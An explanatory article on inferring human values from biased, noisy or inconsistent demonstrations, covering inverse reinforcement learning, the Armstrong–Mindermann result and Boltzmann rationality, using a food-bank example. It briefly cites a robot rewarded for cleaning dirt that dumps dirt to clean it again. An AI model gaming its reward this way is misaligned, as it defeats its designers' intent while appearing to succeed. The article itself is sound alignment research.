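# Learning values from flawed, biased or inconsistent human demonstrators

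## What demonstrations can teach, and how demonstrators fall short

In learning values from demonstration, an AI agent works out what to aim for by observing people, instead of pursuing aims that a programmer has written down. The demonstrator is the person whose actions or choices serve as evidence. Drivers, nurses and charity workers can be demonstrators, and so can the many people whose writing is used to train a language model. None of them always lives up to their own values. They make mistakes, favour themselves and their friends, and have predictable biases that they don't notice. An agent that assumes their behaviour always reflects their values will learn these failings too, but a designer who filters out too much may also remove something that people cared about.

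### Why anyone would teach values this way

People are bad at writing objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) recalls a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Even a designer who avoids such mistakes has to put trade-offs into numbers. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a task where this is hard. Someone would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, as *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out. Most drivers could not answer, yet they drive reasonably well. A food-bank manager may likewise allocate parcels sensibly for years without knowing exactly how much a sick child should count relative to three weeks without a delivery.

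Learning from demonstration can also be safer and cheaper than learning by trial and error, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. But they warn that if the expert's behaviour is poor or inconsistent, imitation may not give the performance the designer wanted. That warning matters more for ethics than for robotics.

The evidence comes in several forms. The tidiest is a log that pairs each situation with what the person did, such as a driver's position on the road and the movement of the steering wheel. Another is a set of choices between options. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and gave them facts such as each patient's years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.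 A third form is human-written text, which is plentiful and messy. In an essay on mis-specified models, Steinhardt and Evans count history books and literature among the possible sources, along with online video. But a book isn't already divided into situations and actions, so someone has to divide it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, which may not reveal anything about his values. Software that labels the blow as an action like any other assumes, before the learning starts, that it does reveal something about them.

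### Copying behaviour and inferring a reward

Suppose a food bank volunteer repeatedly chooses which of two households gets a parcel. Each household's form shows a need score from 0 to 10, and the food bank intends parcels to go by need alone. A real food bank would weigh illness, family size and many other factors, but a single score makes the volunteer's errors easy to see.

A reward function is a numerical score over situations and actions that represents what someone values. Here, the intended reward function gives each parcel as many points as the need score of the household that receives it. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. The volunteer's policy is how often she picks each household in each kind of pairing. The planner is the process, including its flaws, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The volunteer's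 planner includes reading the forms, comparing the scores and anything else that sways her. An observer sees her choices but not the reward function or planner that produced them.

Imitation means training an agent to reproduce that behaviour directly. The designer collects pairs of situations and actions, chooses a type of model, and fits it so that its predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The method is simple and often works, but it is prone to drift. Small errors lead the agent into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. For example, an imitator that kept passing over one household would soon face a backlog that the volunteer never let build up. One remedy that Gammelli and colleagues describe is to let the agent act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, and add her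 answers to the training data.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour and looks for a policy that scores well on it. The textbook's example is a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot that imitates an expert learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply on any street. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

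If a learner can separate a flawed person's reward from their planner, it can also pursue that reward with a better planner. An agent that had learned "parcels go by need" and never misread a form would do the volunteer's job better than she does. It should pursue the reward on behalf of the people it serves, without adopting their wants as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning should not come to want coffee itself.

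In a common version the designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

reward = w₁ × need + w₂ × friend + w₃ × at the desk

The second-to-last feature is 1 if the receiving household is a friend of the volunteer, and the last is 1 if the household has someone standing at the desk. Each is 0 otherwise. The algorithm guesses the weights, finds the policy that does best under them, compares the result with the demonstrator's record, and revises the guess. Abbeel and Ng's method compares running totals of the features, here the amount of need served and the numbers of parcels that go to friends and to people at the desk. The designer doesn't need to find the true weights, because if the agent's expected totals come within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected reward is within ε of hers for any true weights whose overall length is at most one.

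That guarantee is less reassuring when the demonstrator is flawed. The agent will be about as good as the volunteer, but it will also send about as many parcels to her friends, because that number is one of the totals it matches.

Another difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, however careful the demonstrator is. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy then scores the same. Algorithms therefore need a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The result is only a set of weights, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that learned rewards are generally not tied explicitly to particular human values or ethical principles.

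### Three flaws in one volunteer

The volunteer misreads forms at random, favours her friends, and favours whoever is at the desk. Suppose she ranks households by need, but friendship sways her as much as four points of need would, and presence at the desk as much as three. Suppose her misreadings also make her pick the household she would otherwise rank lower in 25 cases out of 100 when the gap is one point, in 10 out of 100 when it is two points, and more rarely when it is larger. These figures are invented. The table gives 100 choices of each kind between a household with need 7, always a stranger waiting outside, and a household with need 5.

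| The household at 5 is | Parcels to need 7 | Parcels to need 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a stranger waiting outside | 90 | 10 |
| a friend waiting outside | 10 | 90 |
| a stranger at the desk | 25 | 75 |

The ten wrong parcels in the top row are mistakes. They favour no particular sort of household, and they become rarer as the gap in need widens. Anyone who collects enough of her choices can still tell that she gives according to need, because most of the choices fit that pattern.

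Presence at the desk, by contrast, sways her the same way every time, so the household at 5 counts as an 8 and usually wins. This is a systematic bias, a departure from her own values in a predictable direction, so it does not average out. More observations would only make a naive learner more confident in the wrong answer. She would be dismayed to see the record, since she does not want to reward people for being at the desk.

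When one of the households is a friend's, she knows that the other is needier and gives her friend the parcel anyway, because she wants the friend to have it. She is competently pursuing a different goal, not making a planning error. If her planner were improved, say with larger print and time to reflect, the misreadings would stop and the pull of the desk would presumably fade, but her friends would get the parcel 100 times out of 100. Better planning makes this problem worse because the fault is in her reward function.

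An imitator that always copies the volunteer's most common choice in each row can also make her favouritism worse. It removes her random slips without doing any harm, and sends every parcel in the top row to the household at 7. But in the other two rows it sends every parcel to the household at 5, which turns her frequent favouritism into a fixed rule.

IRL alone does not solve this problem. The lower two rows of the table differ only in size, and nothing in them shows that one is a goal and the other a lapse. A learner that allowed only for random slips would conclude that she values all three features, at one point per unit of need, four for a friend and three for the desk. Calling the last two errors requires a normative assumption, a premise about which behaviour is an error and which expresses a value. Observation alone cannot provide that premise, so in this example the food bank stipulates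 it. Another charity might think that a person who has walked two miles to the desk has some claim on the parcel, in which case the same 75 choices would be partly right.

### False beliefs and wavering

People also act on false beliefs. Suppose a man gives £20 to a street collector for flood victims, and the collector pockets it. The donor's values and reasoning were sound, but a learner that assumed he knew the truth would conclude that he wanted to enrich a swindler. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what data value learning needs, distinguishes false beliefs from bias because the person plans well, but for a world that differs from the real one. The same would be true of the volunteer if she passed over the household at 7 because she wrongly believed that a church had fed it the day before.

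Inconsistency over time is harder to classify. If a woman resolves every Sunday to visit her father in his care home on Wednesday, but stays at home every Wednesday, a learner that counted visits would conclude that she doesn't care about him. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models such cases with hyperbolic discounting, a standard model in psychology. Its simplest form divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts like this prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. Offered $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, which is worth $3.44 now against $3.23, but when day 30 arrives they prefer the $100. The paper's own example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model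 could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Some inconsistency reflects a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues asked each participant about six of the study's kidney cases twice in every session, over at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a case about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the considerations conflicted. Random slips would produce that last result, since they are most common in close calls. But some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to fluctuate without any direction. The researchers want an AI system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they concede that choices alone give little evidence of the cause. For example, a volunteer who stops favouring her friends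 may have reconsidered, or she may be responding to a new supervisor.

### From perfect experts to biased ones

IRL started by assuming that demonstrators act optimally. Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) posed the problem, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the first well-known methods for extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Ng and Russell knew the assumption was strong and named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work. Abbeel and Ng (2004) kept the assumption and treated the expert as trying to maximise a reward.

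Later methods allowed for noisy experts. Maximum margin planning (2006) let the demonstrator fall short of the best policy at a penalty, so imperfect demonstrations no longer forced the algorithm to return the useless answer of zero reward. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution over reward functions, and in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL. Both treat the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses at random but is exponentially more likely to choose better options. This assumption has lasted, and a descendant of the 2008 method was the most popular formulation in the field when Gleave and Toyer wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

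Noise of that kind accounts for the volunteer's misreadings but not for her other two failings. Evans and colleagues made this objection in 2016 and built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into their model of the demonstrator. The same year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a person who knows a robot is watching may deliberately behave less efficiently to teach it. Work on dropping the assumption of optimality continues, as the title of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) indicates. Research on machine ethics has been slower to change. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work published before January 2024, still describes IRL in that field as learning from an ethical policy that an expert demonstrates, which takes the expert's ethics as given.

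### What a designer has to decide

A designer who gives up that assumption has to make several decisions in order. The first is whether to use demonstrations at all, and whose. A food bank with one partial volunteer might do better to record five. Next, somebody with the standing to do so has to decide what counts as an error, because there is no point in modelling the volunteer's tendency to favour people at the desk until it has been ruled an error. The designer can then choose a model of the demonstrator, with either random slips alone or slips plus particular biases. Self-interest needs separate treatment, since a perfect model of the volunteer's planner would still leave her friends in her reward function. The next decision is whether the agent should stop at her standard or use demonstrations of uneven quality to infer a better allocation than any of them shows. Testing comes last,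 and it has to look for failures in both directions. One trial would set a stranger with need 9 against a friend with need 2 who is standing at the desk. Another would make the friend the needier of the two, to check that the agent has not learned to penalise friends.

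## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The food bank had to stipulate that favouring people at the desk was an error, because nothing in the volunteer's record showed it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that neither a longer record nor a cleverer analysis of the same one would help. Their paper, which the machine-learning conference NIPS accepted in 2018, contains a very short proof about what behaviour can reveal, and a longer, more disputable argument that adding a preference for simple explanations is still not enough to separate values from errors.

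### Every reward fits every record

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The planner produces a policy p(R) from the reward, and they call the pair compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals the person's policy π.

To rule out a lack of data as the problem, they assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. An observer of the volunteer would know how often she would pick each household in every possible pairing, and would learn nothing more by watching her.

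Even so, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour under some planner. For any reward, such as one point for each parcel that goes to a house with a red door, we can define a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the volunteer's actual policy. This planner is absurd, but it matches her behaviour exactly, so no observation of her choices counts against it.

Conversely, any planner that can produce the behaviour will produce it for some reward. For the noisy planner assumed in maximum entropy IRL, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a suitable reward exists whenever the person has some chance of taking every action. An algorithm that assumes this planner will return a reward for almost any demonstrator, so getting a reward back is no evidence that the demonstrator plans that way.

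This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one in IRL. When the learner knows the planner, much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding ten points to all of them leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that, for noisy planners, behaviour determines the reward up to a term that depends on the situation and doesn't alter the policy, such as five extra points for either choice on a rainy day. Watching the person in more environments can narrow the reward further, but not when the planner is unknown, because the observer in the proof already knows what the person would do everywhere.

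### Eighty parcels out of a hundred

Take a new count of the volunteer's choices. In 100 pairings of a household at the desk with need 4 and an absent household with need 6, she gives 80 parcels to the household at the desk. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational, so that her odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the power of β times the difference in reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably she picks the better option, and at zero she picks by pure chance. Let β be 1 and let each point of need be worth one unit of reward. If presence at the desk carries a weight w, then

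80/20 = e^(4 + w − 6), so w = 2 + ln 4, or about 3.4.

The earlier figures gave presence three points. The new sample and a rounder value of β account for the difference.

The 3.4 points could be part of her reward function, perhaps because she thinks people who have made the journey deserve something for it. Or her reward could be need alone, while the sight of someone waiting pulls her attention and in effect adds 3.4 points to that household's score. The total is the same either way, so both readings predict 80 parcels here. They also make the same prediction for every other pairing. If the absent household's need were 9, both would predict that the household at the desk gets about 17 parcels in 100.

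Another reading is that she likes giving to people who need less. If each point of need lowers her reward by 0.69 and presence does not affect it, the model again predicts 80.

| Reading | Parcels to need 4 at the desk, against an absent 6 | Parcels to need 4, both absent | What an agent would do in the first pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values need and presence | 80 | 12 | give to the 4 |
| She values need, and presence distracts her | 80 | 12 | give to the 6 |
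| She prefers less need | 80 | 80 | give to the 4 |

A comparison of two absent households rules out the last row. The volunteer's earlier record contains one, in which she gave 90 of 100 parcels to the needier of two strangers waiting outside. More data help in this case because the readings predict different behaviour. No comparison of households separates the first two rows, though an agent would act on them in opposite ways. An agent that treats presence as a value when it is a distraction loses two points of need on every such parcel, and one that filters presence out when it is a value loses about 1.4 points each time.

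An experiment couldn't settle the question without an assumption about which choices reveal her values. Suppose the food bank gives her a quiet room and plenty of time, and she stops favouring whoever is at the desk. Perhaps the person's presence had only distracted her. But perhaps she values responding to the person in front of her, and in the quiet room there was nobody in front of her. Treating the quiet-room choices as the better guide assumes that her values show in calm choices rather than hurried ones. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from her choices.

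Economists met this problem earlier. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin consider a person who always shares with others when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to escape guilt and would have been happier if nobody had offered her the chance. She makes the same choices in both cases. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that every judgement about welfare rests on assumptions that choices cannot reveal, even if people are perfectly rational. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues prove a related result for users who misperceive outcomes in a fixed way.

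### How badly a guess can go

An agent that does not know the planner can fall far short of the best possible reward. Suppose an agent must allocate 100 parcels, choosing for each between a household with need 6 and one with need 4, and does not know how the volunteer's behaviour relates to her values. Two of the rewards it must consider are "a point for each unit of need served" and the negative of that. If the agent sends 70 parcels to the needier households, it falls 60 points short of the best possible score under the first reward and 140 points short under the second. For any other division, the two shortfalls also add up to 200, so one of them is always at least 100.

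The general result uses the same trick of setting a reward against its negative. Regret is the best total that any policy could earn under a reward, minus what the agent's policy earns. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), proved that whatever policy an agent follows, some reward makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible:

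max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The bound comes from work on agents whose reward signal might be corrupted in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to demonstrations by treating a flawed planner as the corruption. In the parcel example, the agent can limit its worst-case loss to 100 points by tossing a coin for each parcel, which means ignoring the volunteer altogether.

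The bound concerns the worst case, and nobody believes that the volunteer secretly wants parcels to go to the least needy. But to call that reward improbable, a learner needs some view about planners. The probability of seeing her behaviour, given a reward, is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is how probable each planner was before anyone observed her. Observing her behaviour rules out the pairs that don't fit it, but doesn't change the relative odds of the pairs that do. Those odds therefore have to come from something other than her behaviour.

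### Why simpler explanations do not help

Simplicity is an obvious source of the extra assumptions needed to separate values from errors. Several theories often fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the principle that scientists should prefer the simplest. A standard way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. Favouring short programs often lets learning algorithms get around impossibility proofs. One NIPS reviewer of the draft (2018) said that its regret bound was much the same as that of Everitt and colleagues, and that its main new contribution was the claim that simplicity fails.

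Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on some very short explanations that nobody would accept. They call three of these degenerate. The pair in the last row of the table is different because it reverses a sensible explanation.

| Pair | What the volunteer wants | How she plans | What an agent pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome scores zero | She acts as she does whatever she wants | Anything at all |
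| Greedy | To do what she does, with 1 point for each choice she makes and 0 for any other | She takes the highest-scoring action | Copy her, favouritism included |
| Anti-greedy | Not to do what she does, with −1 for each choice she makes and 0 for any other | She takes the lowest-scoring action | Whatever she would not do |
| Flipped | The opposite of what she seems to want | She reliably aims at the opposite of what she wants | Give to the less needy household |

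The degenerate pairs are short because they add only a few lines to a description of the volunteer's behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her choices is 10,000 bits long, and a 50-bit routine is enough to run a planner on a reward. Then no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because adding the routine to a shorter pair would reproduce her choices in under 10,000 bits. The indifferent pair consists of the 10,000-bit program, a wrapper that makes it ignore the reward it is given, and a reward of zero. If the wrapper and reward add 100 bits, the pair is 10,100 bits long, within 150 bits of the shortest pair possible. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need similar wrappers, since finding the highest or lowest score takes only a short loop.

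Any sensible pair (p, R) has a flipped version, with reward −R and a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. They add very little code, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. In the Boltzmann model, the flip changes β from 1 to −1 and reverses the sign of every weight. The model then describes a volunteer who hates meeting need and usually picks the option she likes less, but still gives 80 out of 100 parcels to the household at the desk.

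Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more lifelike case, a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that the tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she was counting cards or judging Bob's manner, but only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stood for that. A human brain has no labels. In practice, people would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would help, but add that interpreting her play already requires many assumptions about human motives.

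None of this yet shows that the razor would favour a degenerate pair over a sensible one. That would require the sensible pair to be clearly longer, which the paper conjectures. One argument for the conjecture is that a sensible account of a person has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people's values would have to say how much of each price was error. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because they treat people as either never making mistakes (the indifferent and greedy pairs) or always making them (the anti-greedy pair).

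Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of irrationality contain information that isn't in the behaviour. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and experiments in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational. They also point out that thinkers have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality. A reviewer of the draft objected that its assumption about complexity was strong and unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading the reply. The final version still presents the assumption as a conjecture.

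### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could propose instead that the universe began with nothing and has a single law, which lists everything that happens. The recipe for the indifferent pair also produces this theory, which is only slightly longer than the shortest account of the same events. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of physics.

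The objection also exposes a gap in the case for the conjecture. A sensible account of the volunteer may be very long, but so is any account of her behaviour, and the conjecture depends on whether the sensible account is longer than the shortest program that reproduces her choices. Perhaps that program reads the need scores, adds something for friends and for the desk, and chooses with some noise. The indifferent pair would then be this program plus a wrapper, which would make it slightly longer than the sensible pair. This possibility is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved about the degenerate pairs.

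Physicists and value learners need different things from a theory. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the paper, describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions, so an engineer could use either. Two reward functions that predict the same human behaviour are not interchangeable, because an agent will maximise whichever one it learns.

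Defenders of the objection can fairly reply that physics does more than predict, but this doesn't rescue value learning. To work out what would have happened if someone had published the nuclear launch codes, a physicist has to change the initial conditions and keep the laws. A law that only listed events would imply that publishing the codes made no difference. The observer in the theorem, however, already knows what the volunteer would do in every situation that never arose. A physicist who knew as much about the universe could answer the question about the launch codes. The observer would still have to decide whether the 3.4 points reflect the volunteer's values or an error.

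Other repairs do no better. One is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, because people have limited time to think. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in an appendix that the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. The penalty also fails to rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the code that computes the reward. Another repair is to add what people say about themselves, since someone who says "I should be exercising" seems to be pointing out their own error. But talking is also behaviour, and a learner has to assume that the speaker is sincere and understands their own values.

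The objection therefore weakens the conjecture but does not affect the proofs. The razor may well favour a sensible account of people over the three degenerate ones, but every reward still fits every record, and a reward and its opposite are still about equally simple. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a ten-bit advantage would make one of them about a thousand times likelier than the other. But which one gets the advantage can depend on the programming language, and the choice of language is a poor reason to believe that the volunteer wants to feed people. For designers, the most important pair is two accounts that no critic would call degenerate, one that puts the 3.4 points for presence in the reward and one that puts them in the planner. Their programs are almost exactly the same length, so the razor does not help designers choose between them.

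### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, and they connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Such an assumption can be modest. Assuming that "presence at the desk is not a reason to give someone a parcel" is enough for the learner to interpret the 80 choices and infer that the distraction is worth 3.4 points. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a learner infer the rest in this way.

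The most common normative assumption is a fixed planner. A designer who assumes that the volunteer is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 rules out all the degenerate pairs and the flipped one. Even requiring β to be positive is a normative assumption, because it means that people tend to do what they value. Few would dispute that, but the designer has also assumed that every consistent tendency is a value, including the pull of the desk. This second assumption is far more doubtful, and designers adopt it when they use the formula, without having to defend it.

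A designer can instead use tasks on which the reward is already known. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman bets on coin tosses, and nobody doubts that she prefers more money to less. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails she does the reverse. She evidently believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that, after three heads, she then chooses a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she must prefer four oranges to five apples. An observer who assumed that she understood the odds could not have worked this out so easily, and might have missed her preference for oranges.

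The food bank could do something similar with a training exercise, giving the volunteer invented households and telling her to decide strictly by need. If presence at the desk still swayed her by 3.4 points, the learner would attribute that to her planner and subtract it from her real choices.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner. This method could infer rewards better than one that assumed the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues skip the planner. They train a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples paired with the correct rewards. The model scored close to the maximum on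 Shah and colleagues' test and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations.

These methods still depend on normative assumptions. Someone has to supply the correct rewards, and people must behave the same way during training and use. Schwarzer and colleagues state the second condition, which could easily fail at the food bank. A volunteer who ignores a cardboard cut-out at the desk during training may still find it hard to turn away a tired man with a child, and the learner would then mistake her distraction for a value. Or she might follow the rule in the exercise while privately thinking it too strict, and her real choices would then express a value that the exercise did not reveal.

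People's judgements of one another can also supply the premise. People routinely decide that a friend was drunk, tired or fooling himself, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour alone. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the role of these assumptions with two examples. An AI system might infer that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and does so only because he can't wake up without it. By the same reasoning, it might infer that people who have never taken heroin are making a mistake, because they would want it if they tried it. Both inferences can fit the behaviour perfectly. Most people would consider the one about coffee but immediately reject the one about heroin, and a learner could use that reaction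 as evidence.

Shared judgements are less reliable in closer cases. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with things as trivial as question order, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people truly prefer. If a food bank asked five volunteers whether presence at the desk should count, they might confidently disagree, and the food bank would still have to decide whose judgement to use.

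## Treating errors as random noise and weighting unreliable demonstrators

Designers who need an assumption about human error usually assume that it is random. Their algorithms treat each choice as a noisy measurement of what the person values, and rely on large numbers of choices to cancel out the noise. This is simple to specify, because a single number, the rationality coefficient β, describes how reliable a demonstrator is. But someone has to set β, and reliability varies between people and, for the same person, from case to case.

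### The Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model applies to any number of options, not only to pairs of households. It gives the probability that a person takes action a in situation s as

P(a | s) = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, usually discounted for delay. The sum runs over every available action b, which makes the probabilities add up to one. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks the better actions. For a demonstration with many steps, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps.

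A comparison between two options, A and B, is simpler:

P(A over B) = e^(β × r(A)) / (e^(β × r(A)) + e^(β × r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two options. Only the difference between them matters, because the odds of choosing A over B are e^(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose the volunteer chooses household A over household B in 73 of 100 cases. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So β times the difference in reward is about 1. If β is 1, giving to A is worth about one unit more than giving to B, and if β is 0.5, about two units more. A careful volunteer who sees a small difference can therefore choose A just as often as a careless one who sees a large difference.

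The scale of the inferred rewards doesn't matter to an agent that only has to choose between A and B, since A is better either way. It matters once the agent weighs the difference between them against something else. Suppose A's street closes, and each delivery there now needs a detour that reduces the reward by 1.5 units. The agent should switch to B if β is 1 and stay with A if β is 0.5. The scale also matters when an agent adds up rewards inferred from several people. If two volunteers make identical choices, the agent infers larger rewards for the one with the lower assumed β, who therefore has more influence on the total.

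We therefore have to fix either β or the scale of reward using something other than the choices. One way is to make each point of need worth one unit of reward. The volunteer's choices between strangers waiting outside then determine β. She picked the needier household in 75 cases out of 100 when the gap was one point, and in 90 out of 100 when it was two. The first figure gives β = ln 3, or about 1.1, and the second gives the same value, since half of ln 9 is ln 3. This works only because the food bank has stipulated that need is what counts and that every point counts equally.

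### When random errors cancel out

The model works well when errors scatter in all directions, serious errors are rarer than minor ones, and there is plenty of data. A count of 73 out of 100 choices leaves the true rate uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so with β at 1 the difference in reward could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. Ten thousand choices at the same rate would narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.04.

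The condition that serious errors must be rare is easy to overlook. With β at 1.1, the volunteer should choose a household with need 2 over one with need 9 only about once in 2,200 choices. But if somebody puts one form in a hundred in the wrong tray, she will make that error far more often, because a misplaced form can cause a wrong choice as easily when the gap is large as when it is small. The learner then has to lower β for all her choices or infer a spurious value to explain the odd parcels.

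Systematic bias, such as the pull of the desk, breaks the condition that errors scatter, so more data do not help.

### Setting β by person and by type of feedback

Programmers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or use one value for every kind of evidence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether this does harm. Their alternative was to calibrate β by giving a person a known reward to pursue, recording the person's choices, and picking the β that made those choices most probable. The food bank could fit the volunteer's β in the same way, using the training exercise in which she decides strictly by need.

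Their simulations used small grid worlds in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The simulated person could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or press an emergency stop at the point where the robot's path ought to end. For each type of feedback, the researchers fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. When the person was very noisy, inferences with the fitted β were much better than those with a β of 1 and about as good as those with the true value.

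Guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low, because a learner that assumes a high β treats every slip as strong evidence of what the demonstrator values. Suppose a tired volunteer, whose true β is 0.2, makes five choices between households with needs of 7 and 5, and picks the less needy one three times. That would happen in nearly a quarter of such sets. The learner is deciding between two rewards, one that adds a point for each unit of need served and one that subtracts a point. Two of the wrong choices cancel the two right ones, leaving one wrong choice as net evidence. If the learner assumes a β of 3, that choice makes the wrong reward about 400 times as likely as the right one. With β at 0.2, the ratio is only 1.5, and further choices can easily reverse it.

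A low guess for β does less harm if the person turns out to be reliable. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. They advise designers who cannot estimate β well to guess low. Their learner, however, chose from a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards. A learner free to change the scale of the rewards could respond to a lower β by inferring larger ones.

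The researchers also simulated people whose errors were not random. One was short-sighted, one gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a path, and one misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Fitting β helped with the first two biases, although a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β made no difference for the third. The best β for an over-optimistic person varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted during calibration did not carry over. When short-sightedness was extreme, the Boltzmann model described the behaviour closely, but almost every candidate reward fitted it equally well, so a good fit did not show that the learner had found the right reward.

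Different types of feedback also call for different values of β. Choosing the better of two finished delivery plans is easier than drawing up a plan for forty parcels, so a volunteer's comparisons probably deserve a higher β than her demonstrations. Even at the same β, the two can differ in how informative they are. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative when the person was highly reliable, but comparisons were more informative when the person was not. A demonstrator can choose from a huge number of paths, and a noisy one often takes a path that reveals little about the reward. With comparisons, the person chooses between only two options, which the learner can select to be informative.

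A learner that can choose its own questions needs a good estimate of β before it asks them. In one simulation, the person's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, and having the right values was particularly important for deciding which type of feedback to request.

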